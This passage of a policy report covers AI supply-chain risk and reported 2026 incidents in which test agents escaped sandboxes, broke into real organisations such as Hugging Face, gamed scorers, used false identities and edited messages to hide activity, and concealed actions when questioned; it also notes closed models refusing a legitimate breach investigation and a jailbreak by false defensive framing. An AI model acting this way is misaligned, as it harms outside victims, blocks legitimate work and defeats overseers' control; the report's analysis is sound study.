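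Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, while Hegseth announced that defence contractors could no longer do business with it. The formal designation came on 3 March. Hegseth relied on two statutes, including the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, which was also the basis for the later order against DeepSeek. The Pentagon then gave its staff 180 days to remove all Anthropic products and barred contractors from using them in Pentagon work, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*.

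### Contract terms and trained behaviour

The government's case was mainly about the supplier's power. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that the government argued in a court filing that Anthropic might manipulate its models to undermine the military's use of classified systems. In April, Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, made the broader claim that operational control belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company", as MeriTalk reported.

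Anthropic had less power over Claude Gov than this suggests. The Pentagon's risk assessment relied on the claim that Anthropic had secret access to the model after deployment, but the government later backed away from that claim. It also conceded that Claude was in itself no riskier than any other "black box" model. Anthropic couldn't see how the military used Claude Gov. A monitoring tool gave prompts a risk score, but Anthropic couldn't see the scores and the tool couldn't change the model's behaviour. The limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons existed only in the contract, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them.

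If the Pentagon owned Claude outright, the contract limits would disappear, but any refusals Anthropic had trained into it would remain. The nearest example in the case is from 2025, when the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem, and the court found no sign that the agency suspected malice.

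The government was arguing about who commands the system, but Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons was partly about how the system behaves. If Claude can't carry out autonomous attacks reliably, a contract that gives the Pentagon full control won't make it reliable.

### Two courts and two statutes

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. It found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its criticism and had denied it a fair process before acting. The statute covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system, and the court held that Anthropic was not an adversary. It also thought the government's conduct was inconsistent. Hegseth had threatened to declare Anthropic essential to national security days before he declared it a threat, and the Pentagon kept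 negotiating with the company afterwards.

The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the designation under the Supply Chain Security Act on 25 September, by two votes to one. That law covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product. The majority held that Anthropic had manipulated Claude by training it not to perform certain tasks, and that the law didn't require a bad motive. It also found that the Pentagon had acted because of the contract dispute, not Anthropic's public statements. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" should cover only subversive or deceptive acts, and that the majority had allowed the government to blacklist any contractor whose lawful terms it disliked.

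The majority's reading makes the two kinds of risk harder to tell apart, because the government can now use a supply chain law against a domestic company over a refusal it has openly trained into its model. The reading may also apply well beyond AI. Lawyers writing in National Law Review warn that any provider able to cut off a customer for not paying, or to issue a software update, could count as a supply chain risk.

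On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The company argued that the decision exposes American firms to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, before the court had decided, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case. For now, Anthropic has a permanent injunction in California, but the Supply Chain Security Act designation remains in force (National Law Review, *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*).

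The designation may also have hurt the Pentagon. Seventeen former security officials, who supported a rehearing, pointed to the Pentagon's continued interest in Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model with advanced cyber abilities (MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). They also warned that developers would hesitate to adopt safeguards if the Pentagon could blacklist them for doing so. In June, OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber beat Anthropic's Mythos 5 on key tests, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*. Losing one model may not matter much while rivals are just as good, but most countries have fewer choices than the Pentagon.

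### The export directive of June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before the company could provide its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person anywhere in the world, including those living in the United States. *Sovereign by necessity?*, by Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) of the University of Surrey, cites reports that someone had found a way around the models' safeguards. The bypass reportedly exposed the models' ability to find unknown software flaws and write working attack code.

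Anthropic couldn't quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. Customers who used them through the big cloud platforms lost access too, some in the middle of a task. A second letter on 26 June exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos, the more specialised model. International access to Fable, the more widely used one, returned on 1 July with tighter safeguards, after an interruption of at most 19 days.

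Earlier American export controls covered chips and, briefly, model weights. In January 2025 the Biden administration adopted a rule that put the weights of the most advanced closed models under export control and sorted countries into three tiers. The Trump administration withdrew it that May, before its main obligations took effect. Lawyers described the June directive as the first use of export controls against access to a running model. The government published no criteria for the directive and at first made no exceptions for allies.

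The episode involved both kinds of risk. The reported weakness was in the model, but the government dealt with it by restricting access, and Fable became available again only after Anthropic strengthened its safeguards. The restriction was meant to keep a capability from adversaries, but friendly users lost access too.

France's president publicly warned that European governments couldn't build on models that somebody might switch off overnight. The shutdown is troubling for an ally because the supplier had done nothing hostile and couldn't have prevented it. A contract with Anthropic was little protection against an order from the US government. Woodward and Rogoyski note that China could also restrict what its companies release, so a country that switches to Chinese models faces the same problem.

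### "Sovereign by necessity?"

In a paper published in August 2026, Woodward and Rogoyski argue that advanced AI is becoming part of a country's cyber defence and that the June directive proved a foreign government can take it away. They cite tests by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre on a simulated company network. Over 18 months, the best public models went from almost no progress to completing more than half of an attack, at about £65 per attempt. Defenders can use the same abilities to find and repair flaws, but only if they have access to the models.

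The case for putting access first rests partly on the view that training their own models is unrealistic for almost all countries. The United States and China hold about 90% of the computing power for developing and running frontier systems. The cost of a leading model's final training run has grown about 3.5 times a year since 2020 and should pass a billion dollars by 2027. A single cluster for training a frontier model draws 25 to 35 times as much power as Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer, which draws about 5 megawatts. Countries that build data centres at home often still depend on others, because the chips are American. About 70% of the national AI projects in one index have a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partners are American.

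Advocates of putting access first recommend a cheaper kind of independence, in which a country runs open-weight or licensed models on its own servers for government and critical infrastructure. This costs tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars. They want important organisations to have at least two suppliers, preferably from different producing countries, and a stored copy of an open-weight model. They also want these organisations to practise switching to the fallback, so that losing a supplier would leave them with worse AI rather than none. Governments, they argue, should negotiate for notice, published criteria and exceptions for allies.

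The history of satellite navigation suggests that promises may not be enough. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000, and afterwards kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Europe paid for its own system, Galileo, despite its alliance with the United States. The comparison is limited because a navigation system built 20 years ago still gives a position, while an AI model that falls behind may be a poor defence against attackers with newer ones.

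The paper has not been peer reviewed. It acknowledges that it generalises from one withdrawal, that much of its evidence about AI attacks comes from a single company, and that its cost figures are uncertain. It also answers the objection that June was an aberration. It argues that governments tend to reuse a power once they have shown that it works, and points to a presidential order that month that set up a standing process for reviewing frontier models before release.

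More seriously, the paper doesn't identify any attack that succeeded because defenders had lost Fable or Mythos. The directive proves that a country can lose access without warning, but not that losing it for three weeks does much damage to security. Woodward and Rogoyski themselves call the exposure "prospective rather than immediate", because most successful intrusions still exploit basic failings such as unpatched software. They think a pound spent on basic security in critical infrastructure almost certainly buys more protection today than one spent on training models.

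### Copying through distillation

A developer can also lose some of its advantage to adversaries through distillation, even if it keeps its weights private. On 8 September 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA), CISA and the FBI accused six Chinese companies of using distillation to copy American models on an industrial scale. The agencies called it the "critical core" of the companies' development strategy in advisory AA26-251A, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026). They wrote that the companies had extracted billions of tokens, or short pieces of text, from American models since at least late 2024.

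The table gives the agencies' allegations about each company, as SecureWorld reports them. Z.AI is the company also known as Zhipu.

| Company | American models it allegedly copied from | Alleged purpose |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Several versions of Claude, GPT and Gemini, and Grok 4 | Legal work, step-by-step reasoning and agent tasks |
| Moonshot AI | Claude Fable 5, GPT-4o and others | Training Kimi K3 and Kimi K2, including software engineering and mathematics |
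| Alibaba | Claude and GPT-5 | Customer service and agent tasks in Qwen |
| MiniMax | Claude and Gemini models | Training its M2 model |
| StepFun | Claude and GPT-5 versions | Coding and agent tasks in Step 4 |
| Z.AI | GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 | Step-by-step reasoning |

The companies allegedly broke the American developers' terms of use by working through resellers and large pools of accounts. According to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*, the agencies said the companies spread their requests over many providers so that no single provider would notice. Developers routinely use distillation to make smaller versions of their own models, and the agencies don't object to the technique itself.

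SecureWorld does not report a reply from any of the six companies. It notes that the agencies said the campaigns had "likely" taken place with the Chinese government's awareness, but offered no direct evidence that the government directed them. The agencies also called DeepSeek's well-known $5.6 million figure for training its V3 model misleading because it leaves out the cost of the data the company had taken, but they gave no independent estimate of the full cost.

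Some of the dates are also a reason for caution. The agencies linked DeepSeek's campaign to its V3 and R1 models, but their list of targets includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, seven months after R1. GPT-5 can't have contributed to the original R1, though it may have helped with later models. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, 15 days after international access to Fable returned. To train K3 on Fable's answers, Moonshot would have had to collect them in those 15 days or before the June shutdown.

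Other specialists doubt that copying explains China's progress. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reports that Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, wrote that distillation couldn't explain away K3's performance. His view deserves some weight because his employer is one of the alleged victims. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert also thinks that people overstate distillation's effect and that distillation is becoming less important as training methods change. If they are right, blocking distillation would slow Chinese developers less than the agencies hope.

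The agencies want American developers to share intelligence about suspicious accounts and limit how fast those accounts can send queries. They also recommend quietly giving suspected copiers worse answers. But a developer can easily mistake a busy customer for a copier, and the customer wouldn't know that its answers had got worse. American officials fear that Chinese suppliers might secretly alter their answers, and the agencies are recommending that American suppliers do the same for a different reason. A foreign ministry that relies on an American model might reasonably worry about suppliers from either country doing this.

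### Attacks with models that anyone can download

With an open-weight model, an attacker doesn't need to copy anything. In October 2026 the American security company CrowdStrike said hackers had used DeepSeek's model in attacks on organisations in 14 countries, according to Bloomberg reporters Ding and Anderson. The number of countries indicates how widely attackers have used the model, but not how much it added to what they could already do.

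Tests on Moonshot's Kimi K3 give a better idea of what an open-weight model can contribute. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and CAISI, the US government's AI testing body, published a joint assessment of the model in July. Woodward and Rogoyski report that K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the best closed models succeeded in six or seven. On a separate set of 41 recent software flaws, K3 never achieved the most serious result, while the most capable closed models did so on about half.

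K3 was therefore clearly weaker, but its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attacks. The testers had switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability, so an ordinary customer would get less help from them than these figures suggest. An attacker can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model.

Keeping weights private doesn't stop attackers from using a model either. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used the company's coding agent against about 30 organisations. The group got the model to carry out the work by presenting it as defensive security. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, although only a few of the intrusions succeeded and the model sometimes produced false results that people had to check. Nobody has independently verified Anthropic's account. If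 it is accurate, the group needed only commercial access and a false explanation of what it was doing.

Keeping a model closed also becomes less useful over time. According to Uren, AISI found in July that the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier. By that estimate, withholding a model with a dangerous ability gives defenders a few months to prepare before someone else publishes a comparable one.

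### China's draft export ban

China's government has its own reasons to worry about the open-weight models its companies release. Webster argued in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (August 2026) that Beijing had not yet decided how to balance openness against control. Open releases had spread Chinese technology around the world, attracted investment and put pressure on American rivals' prices. He doubted that fear of dissidents would lead Beijing to end these releases, because the state watches the Chinese internet closely and the models avoid some political subjects. He thought a cyber threat to Chinese interests was a more likely reason.

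Two months later, China's Ministry of Commerce proposed an export ban on AI tools capable of attacking critical national infrastructure, government networks or military targets. The draft could also restrict the use abroad of language models that officials consider "world-leading", according to Ding and Anderson. Charles Li, an analyst at the security firm TeamT5, says Beijing increasingly sees these abilities as strategic assets. On that view, the rules would help keep an advantage as well as prevent harm.

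Chinese developers are already changing what they release. Tencent reduced the cyber abilities of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November, and Moonshot did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Alibaba also reduced its models' offensive abilities and withheld the weights of its latest flagship Qwen model. Such precautions began before the ministry announced its draft. Z.AI reviewed the security of GLM-5.3 and warned organisations about flaws in their systems before it published the weights in August.

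Keeping the weights private restricts access, whereas reducing a model's hacking ability changes the model itself. Xiaojian Li, founder of the safety company Fangcun AI, thinks leaving hacking material out of the training data is a good but imperfect compromise. Someone with the weights may be able to teach the model what its developer left out. Ding and Anderson give no test results for the weakened models, so it isn't clear how much hacking ability those models have lost.

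The ban could make attacks harder if China adopts it, but it could also leave other countries more dependent. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend open-weight models as insurance against an American cutoff, and many of the best ones are Chinese. The American government may restrict them too. In July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions over distillation. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore want governments to store the weights while they can. Governments would also need the hardware to run the models, since Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised chips for K3.

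### The cost of restriction to defenders

Defenders need many of the same abilities as attackers, and a restriction may hurt the defenders more. Hugging Face, an American company that distributes AI models, had this problem when it investigated a break-in by OpenAI's models in July. It asked leading closed models to analyse the attack, but their safeguards blocked the work because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from a hacker. The company instead used GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from Z.AI, which it ran on its own machines. Uren reports that the analysis covered more than 17,000 recorded events and took hours instead of days.

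Uren concludes that the United States shouldn't ban foreign open-weight models outright. The case supports him, although Hugging Face's problem was the closed models' behaviour rather than its access to them. American developers could solve this problem by giving verified investigators a version that refuses less. Until they do, a ban on Chinese models would remove the tool that worked in this case.

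Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and other technology companies made a similar argument in a joint statement on 24 July. They wrote that defenders need models comparable to those of their attackers, and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. The leading closed-model developers didn't sign the statement when it first appeared, and OpenAI and Anthropic were arguing the opposite in Washington that week. Both camps have a commercial interest in the outcome, so a government would need evidence from independent sources.

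Advocates of restriction reply that release is irreversible, which is a strong argument. The Commerce Department restored access to Fable in less than three weeks, but Moonshot can never take back K3. If a government is unsure how dangerous a model is, waiting means losing some use of it, while releasing the weights too early may give every hostile group a permanent tool. This is a good reason to test models before anyone publishes them, but it does little to justify banning the use of weights that are already public, because careful companies would obey the ban and criminals would keep their copies.

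A middle course is to give defenders access first. Anthropic has made its Mythos Preview model available only to selected organisations for defensive work. Woodward and Rogoyski want such schemes to include allied governments' cyber agencies, infrastructure operators and incident investigators, and to let them keep access when others lose it. This guarantee would have softened the effect of the June directive. But somebody still has to choose the defenders, and a small hospital or a poorer country may be left out even though it faces the same attackers.

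Access rules also depend on approved users being able to control the model. They would not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, because the models involved belonged to OpenAI and escaped from its own test environment.

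## The case for putting the model's own behaviour first

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, though neither OpenAI nor any government wanted them to. OpenAI owned and ran the models, and nobody had stolen or copied them. Advocates of putting the model's behaviour first expect more cases like this as AI agents get better at long tasks. They argue that a government could choose all its suppliers well and still have no protection against such incidents.

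The argument starts with training, where a developer rewards a model for completing tasks but can't list every unacceptable method in advance. If a forbidden shortcut earns the reward, training can strengthen the habit of taking it, which researchers call reward hacking. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the old example of an agent in a boat-racing game that learned to collect the same targets repeatedly instead of finishing the race. "Misalignment" is the broader term for a model's goals or actions departing from what its developer or operator intended. Unlike a backdoor, it can arise without anyone planning it.

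A boat going in circles does no harm, but an agent that can find flaws in software and work for days may break into somebody else's computers as a shortcut. Neither a new owner nor rules about nationality would change the model's tendency to take shortcuts or its ability to carry them out. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) points out that the OpenAI model ran on American chips, in an American data centre, for an American company. The ban on Chinese models that Washington was reportedly considering that week would have made no difference.

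### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could attack software, to decide what safeguards they would need before release. It used a test called ExploitGym, in which an agent must exploit a flaw in a program to retrieve hidden text. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately and without internet access. It had switched off the filters that stop ordinary customers from using its models for hacking, because the filters would have hidden what the models could do.

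The test had 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. The agents rarely gave up on tasks that looked impossible, and some tried increasingly risky methods. They got onto the internet and shared their discoveries on a message board that nobody had authorised. Almost all the tasks they discussed there were among the 198. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the board between 7 and 13 July, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

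The intruder reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company found no tampering with its public models and datasets. When it announced the break-in on 16 July, it didn't know whose model was responsible. OpenAI's own security alert came three days later. OpenAI (2026) also found that its models had used four accounts on four other online services, and it later reported that they had taken over part of its research network. OpenAI said the incident didn't affect its customers' data.

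An investigation by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found that the most common reason the agents gave for joining the attack was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. Agents had quickly worked out how to get the hidden text by cheating, but they expected the scorer to reject answers obtained that way. Early accounts had instead described the agents as stealing the answers to an exam. The break-in didn't improve their scores, because OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check how an agent had found its answer.

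The reasoning the agents wrote as they worked shows that some of them identified the problem. One wrote that the attack was "arguably unauthorized". Another stopped because its instructions didn't cover Hugging Face, then carried on after a fellow agent told it to go ahead. Others refused to take part, but this didn't stop the rest.

OpenAI blamed both misalignment and missing safeguards. It found that probing for hidden files and the limits of its tools had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model involved, and that training had reinforced this behaviour. OpenAI had also left out protections that its customers' versions have. In later tests, the standard ChatGPT software and instructions could make a model more than 100 times less likely to compromise computer systems. A monitor that reads the agents' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before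 the break-in, but OpenAI hadn't used it in this test. These are the company's own estimates. METR and Redwood didn't examine the safeguards because their agreement with OpenAI covered only the agents' behaviour.

### Anthropic's three affected organisations

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own tests. It reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which Claude models had broken into the systems of three outside organisations, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). All six happened in or through an environment built by Irregular, a company that tests models for developers. Anthropic had intended Claude to attack an invented company inside a simulation and told Claude it had no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

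In the most serious case, the invented company shared its name with a real website, and Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four runs, taking credentials and reaching a database with several hundred rows of data. Each time, the model eventually recognised in its reasoning that the system was real, but it didn't stop.

Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry. The package stayed there for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from it to get further into the company's systems. Early on, Mythos 5 had written that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the date on the systems was 2026.

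An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

Anthropic judged the incidents to be closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, since the models had done what they were told under a false description of their surroundings. It saw no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own. This explains most of what happened reasonably well, but it doesn't fully excuse Opus 4.7, which kept going after it had better information. Anthropic also has an interest in the milder diagnosis. METR was still investigating in October, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

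Another developer had a similar incident during Irregular's tests. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 4 August that one of its models had attacked a real website after mistaking it for an invented target of the same name. Again, the model's instructions wrongly stated that it had no internet access.

### The British government's test

Britain's AISI tested whether AI agents could break into a simulated network, running the exercise 122 times with seven models. It wanted to measure what the agents could do under the conditions a human attacker would have, so it deliberately gave them internet access, let them download tools and switched off the developers' filters. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), an agent took action against real people or organisations in 10 of those runs. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

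In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project. It researched the volunteers who maintained the project and created several false identities to pressure one of them into approving the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier messages to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm. An alert about unusual data transfers exposed the activity on 28 July, three days after it began, and AISI stopped the tests within about an hour.

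AISI concluded that the agents were trying to finish the task and had used deception without anyone asking them to. It also blamed its own design of the exercise, because some instructions wrongly implied that the task had no permitted solution and AISI hadn't told the agents how they could use the internet. But in some runs, agents went outside the exercise even though they had everything they needed to solve it properly.

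AISI can't say how far the agents understood that their targets were real, and it warns against generalising from a few events under unusual conditions. The incident is still troubling because AISI exists to test dangerous models and employs specialists to do it, yet in several cases only an alert person prevented a worse result.

### The Kimi K3 test

A milder case involved Moonshot's Kimi K3. The security company Frontier Security was testing how well the model could defend a system and meant to keep it offline, but a configuration error left an internet connection open. K3 found the answer key online and copied the solution, according to The Next Web's *China's Kimi K3 broke out of its test sandbox* (2026). It attacked nobody, and the only harm was an invalid test result.

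Frontier Security's chief executive, Yaron Singer, argued that the case was worse than the American ones in one respect, because anyone can download K3 as it is, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic had tested unreleased models or lowered their safeguards. He called K3 "a very good hacking model", but copying an answer key is poor evidence for that, and the joint British and American assessment in July found K3 clearly weaker at hacking than the best closed models. The incident is better evidence that a Chinese model can have the same habit as American ones. eSecurity Planet's *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap* also quotes the reply that users of the testing tool are responsible for configuring it.

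### Were the operators to blame?

That reply applies well beyond K3, because in each incident the people in charge had made a mistake or given an agent more freedom than it needed. Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* (2026) called the security errors avoidable. OpenAI had the most warning, since one of its teams had seen agents using a message board and the internet in late May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company missed several such signs or failed to act on them. Anthropic says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what Claude did.

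Schneier on Security's *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* (2026) makes a more technical version of this objection. An agent is a model inside a "harness", the software that gives it tools and sets its limits. The operator chooses the harness. The article argues that many other models could have done what OpenAI's did. If so, governments should worry less about a model's character than about how carefully people contain it.

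This explains the K3 incident almost completely and Anthropic's incidents fairly well. It explains less of what happened at OpenAI, where the test gave the agents no direct internet access and they had to break through several barriers to get it. The barriers were flawed, but an agent that accepted them wouldn't have found the flaws.

The best evidence that the models matter comes from cases where different models faced similar conditions. Opus 4.7 continued after recognising a real target, but Anthropic's newer research model stopped. In AISI's exercise, Mythos 5 went out of bounds in nine of its 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35. Neither comparison was a controlled experiment. AISI's runs also weren't fully independent, because some agents found and used accounts and files that an earlier agent had left behind.

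A broader AISI study, published in July, suggests that cheating is common. AISI defined cheating as taking a prohibited or out-of-scope action to reach the goal in a cybersecurity test. Every model it tested tried this at least sometimes, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6% of runs and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. When questioned afterwards, models often did not disclose what they had done.

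Better containment would therefore have prevented much of the damage, but it has to keep improving as the models do. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers don't think stronger security controls alone will prevent similar incidents. Even if the operators deserve all the blame, that doesn't strengthen the case for judging suppliers by nationality, because the operators who made the mistakes were a British government institute and companies that the American government had every reason to consider domestic.

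### What remains after a change of owner

The two-way test usually requires us to imagine the same model under someone else's control. For the Hugging Face break-in, we have some evidence, because other organisations have run GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved.

The first change is to give the model to a trusted owner and host. AISI, part of the British government, is about as trusted as an operator can be, at least in Britain. In AISI's test, the model used a credential that another agent had left in public and opened accounts with outside services that AISI hadn't authorised. At Irregular, an OpenAI model broke into a real website. So the tendency to go outside the exercise remained under new operators.

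The harm was smaller at AISI, where GPT-5.6 Sol took two unauthorised actions and compromised nobody. Greenblatt attributes only about 5% of the activity at Hugging Face to it. An internal research model, which OpenAI has since locked away, did most of the rest. The comparison therefore shows that GPT-5.6 Sol still takes unauthorised actions under a different operator, but not that the whole attack would have happened elsewhere.

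The second change keeps OpenAI as the owner, with the same flawed test, but replaces the model with one that stops when it can't finish a task by permitted means. The break-in then doesn't happen, so by this comparison it was a model risk.

But OpenAI could also have kept the same model and applied the precautions it already used for customers. That would have worked too, and the test leaves it out. As in the Uber crash, a trusted owner had been careless. Changing the owner would still leave a model that may take a forbidden route when a task is hard, and an operator who has to contain it.

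### Models as insiders

Security services already have a way of thinking about trusted insiders who do harm. In June 2026, a month before the break-in, Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) argued in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* that the US government should apply the same thinking to AI models. They work at the AI Policy Network and Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in models.

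The paper takes its definition from the US National Insider Threat Task Force, whose 2012 standards define an insider threat as the danger that someone will use "authorized access, wittingly or unwittingly", to harm national security. The paper reduces this to two elements: an insider has authorised access to information, networks, staff or other important resources, and then takes actions that can damage national security. The insider doesn't need to intend harm, so the definition covers an official who leaks secrets out of conviction as well as one who loses a file.

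Models increasingly have an insider's access. According to the paper, they now run on the Pentagon's classified networks, and more than 1.3 million people have used GenAI.mil. Agents that staff build there may work with the department's most sensitive unclassified data. Knowledge of how an organisation works also counts as access, and a model that helps with planning or looks for weaknesses in government networks may learn a good deal about this.

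The paper's evidence for harmful actions comes mostly from experiments in which models have reported information to outsiders without telling their operators, attempted blackmail, sabotaged tasks and tried to copy their own weights. The paper matches each behaviour to an existing category in insider-threat policy, such as a leak, sabotage or theft. Models have also lied about what they did and tried to disable the systems overseeing them, which would make any of these actions harder to detect. Ordinary mistakes count too, since a model could accidentally put classified material in the wrong place. Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge that a model that misbehaves in an experiment designed to provoke misbehaviour may not do so in actual use.

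The gap the paper identifies comes partly from wording. Most American insider-threat rules refer to "a person" or to "personnel", so the programmes built on them may not cover software. The government vets employees with security clearances before they get access, checks them continuously afterwards, and monitors what users do on classified networks. No equivalent programme exists for a model with similar access. For this reason, the paper suggests that models may currently pose a greater insider risk than people do.

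Pistillo and colleagues want agencies to test each model adversarially in the setting where it will be used, monitor it continuously and block harmful actions promptly. They also want rules on what behaviour would disqualify a model, and procedures for withdrawing its access. Approval at the time of purchase wouldn't be enough. These measures would apply whatever the supplier's nationality, including to the models on the Pentagon's classified networks, which have already passed its checks on suppliers.

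The summer's incidents strengthened the paper's case. To Hugging Face the agents were outside attackers, but within OpenAI they were much like insiders, abusing their legitimate access to a research network. But the paper goes too far in calling the two risks "functionally indistinguishable". A human spy usually works alone and fears prison, whereas an agency may run thousands of copies of one model, so a single flaw could appear everywhere at once and punishment wouldn't deter them.

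Models also have a security advantage over people, because an agency can put a model through the same temptation a thousand times before giving it access. The tests help only if the model behaves the same way in them as it does at work. Mythos 5 mistook the real internet for a simulation, and an agency would have equal reason to worry about the opposite mistake.

### Regulating conduct and capability instead of origin

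If the danger lies in what a system does, the law should arguably apply to every system that can do it. JP Schnapper-Casteras made this case for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, under the slogan "regulate conduct, not code". He objects to a general ban on Chinese open models partly because it would be hard to define. It would be unclear whether the ban covered a model that an American company ran on its own servers, a version improved by an American start-up, or one hosted by a European company. He would rather enforce existing laws against fraud and the theft of trade secrets, and restrict prohibited companies' access to chips. Schnapper-Casteras is also general counsel of a venture capital firm that invests in AI, so he isn't disinterested.

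By "conduct" he mostly means what people and companies do. Laws against fraud wouldn't have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, since nobody at OpenAI was trying to defraud anyone. Chatham House's version of the argument fits this case better because it concerns the models' own abilities. Chatham House wants Britain not to follow any American ban and to concentrate on evaluating powerful systems, whoever built them, through AISI.

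One practical difficulty, which Chatham House recognises, is that OpenAI's models escaped inside a private research environment, before any outside review would have taken place. The American government's new review periods for models are also voluntary. Rules that apply only when a company releases a model would come too late, so the rules would have to cover internal testing. AISI's own incident shows that they need to cover government testers as well.

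Hugging Face used the Chinese model GLM-5.2 to analyse the attack after closed models refused, which gives another reason not to sort models by country. Fortune (2026) later identified the models that refused as Anthropic's. Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, shares Uren's worry that a ban would hurt defenders, and notes that both the attacking models and the victim were American. Running GLM-5.2 in-house also kept the attack data, and the credentials in it, inside Hugging Face.

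In this case a model's nationality was a poor guide to both danger and usefulness. This doesn't show that Chinese models are generally better for defence. Hugging Face needed a capable model that it could run itself and that wouldn't refuse, and a good American open-weight model might have worked as well. One successful investigation also doesn't prove that GLM-5.2 is free of hidden flaws, and Sherman accepts that Chinese models could contain backdoors. Hugging Face said its experience was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. OpenAI later admitted Hugging Face to its programme for trusted defenders, which gives them better access to its models' cyber abilities.

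The argument for regulating conduct is strongest against a general ban on private use. It's much weaker against rules on what a government buys for itself, and Schnapper-Casteras accepts that the federal government may decline to buy particular products or prefer American ones. A model can also behave perfectly while its host misuses users' data. Testing DeepSeek's answers would not have revealed that the company was sending South Korean users' prompts to another firm in China.

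## Does running a foreign model on one's own servers remove the risk?

A ministry that downloads DeepSeek's weights and runs them on its own server avoids the problem that South Korea's regulator found, because DeepSeek never receives the prompts. Some governments therefore treat a downloaded copy differently from the app, while others restrict both. They disagree about how much risk remains when the data stays on their own servers.

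### One model, four ways of using it

Suppose a ministry analyst wants to use R1, a model DeepSeek published in January 2025, to summarise a tender and write a short program that checks the bids. The analyst could use DeepSeek's phone app, pay for its API, rent the model from an American cloud company, or run it on a machine with no internet connection.

DeepSeek's phone app exposes the most data. According to *Warning Regarding Certain Products of the Company DeepSeek* (2025), by the Czech cybersecurity agency NÚKIB, the app almost certainly collects everything the user gives the chatbot and stores it in China for an unspecified time. It also collects details such as the phone's model, language, time zone and name, and sends some of them unencrypted. An iPhone's name often includes its owner's, so anyone who obtains these details may be able to identify the user. NÚKIB also reports a partner's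 claim that the app sends data to servers in Russia, but gives no evidence for it.

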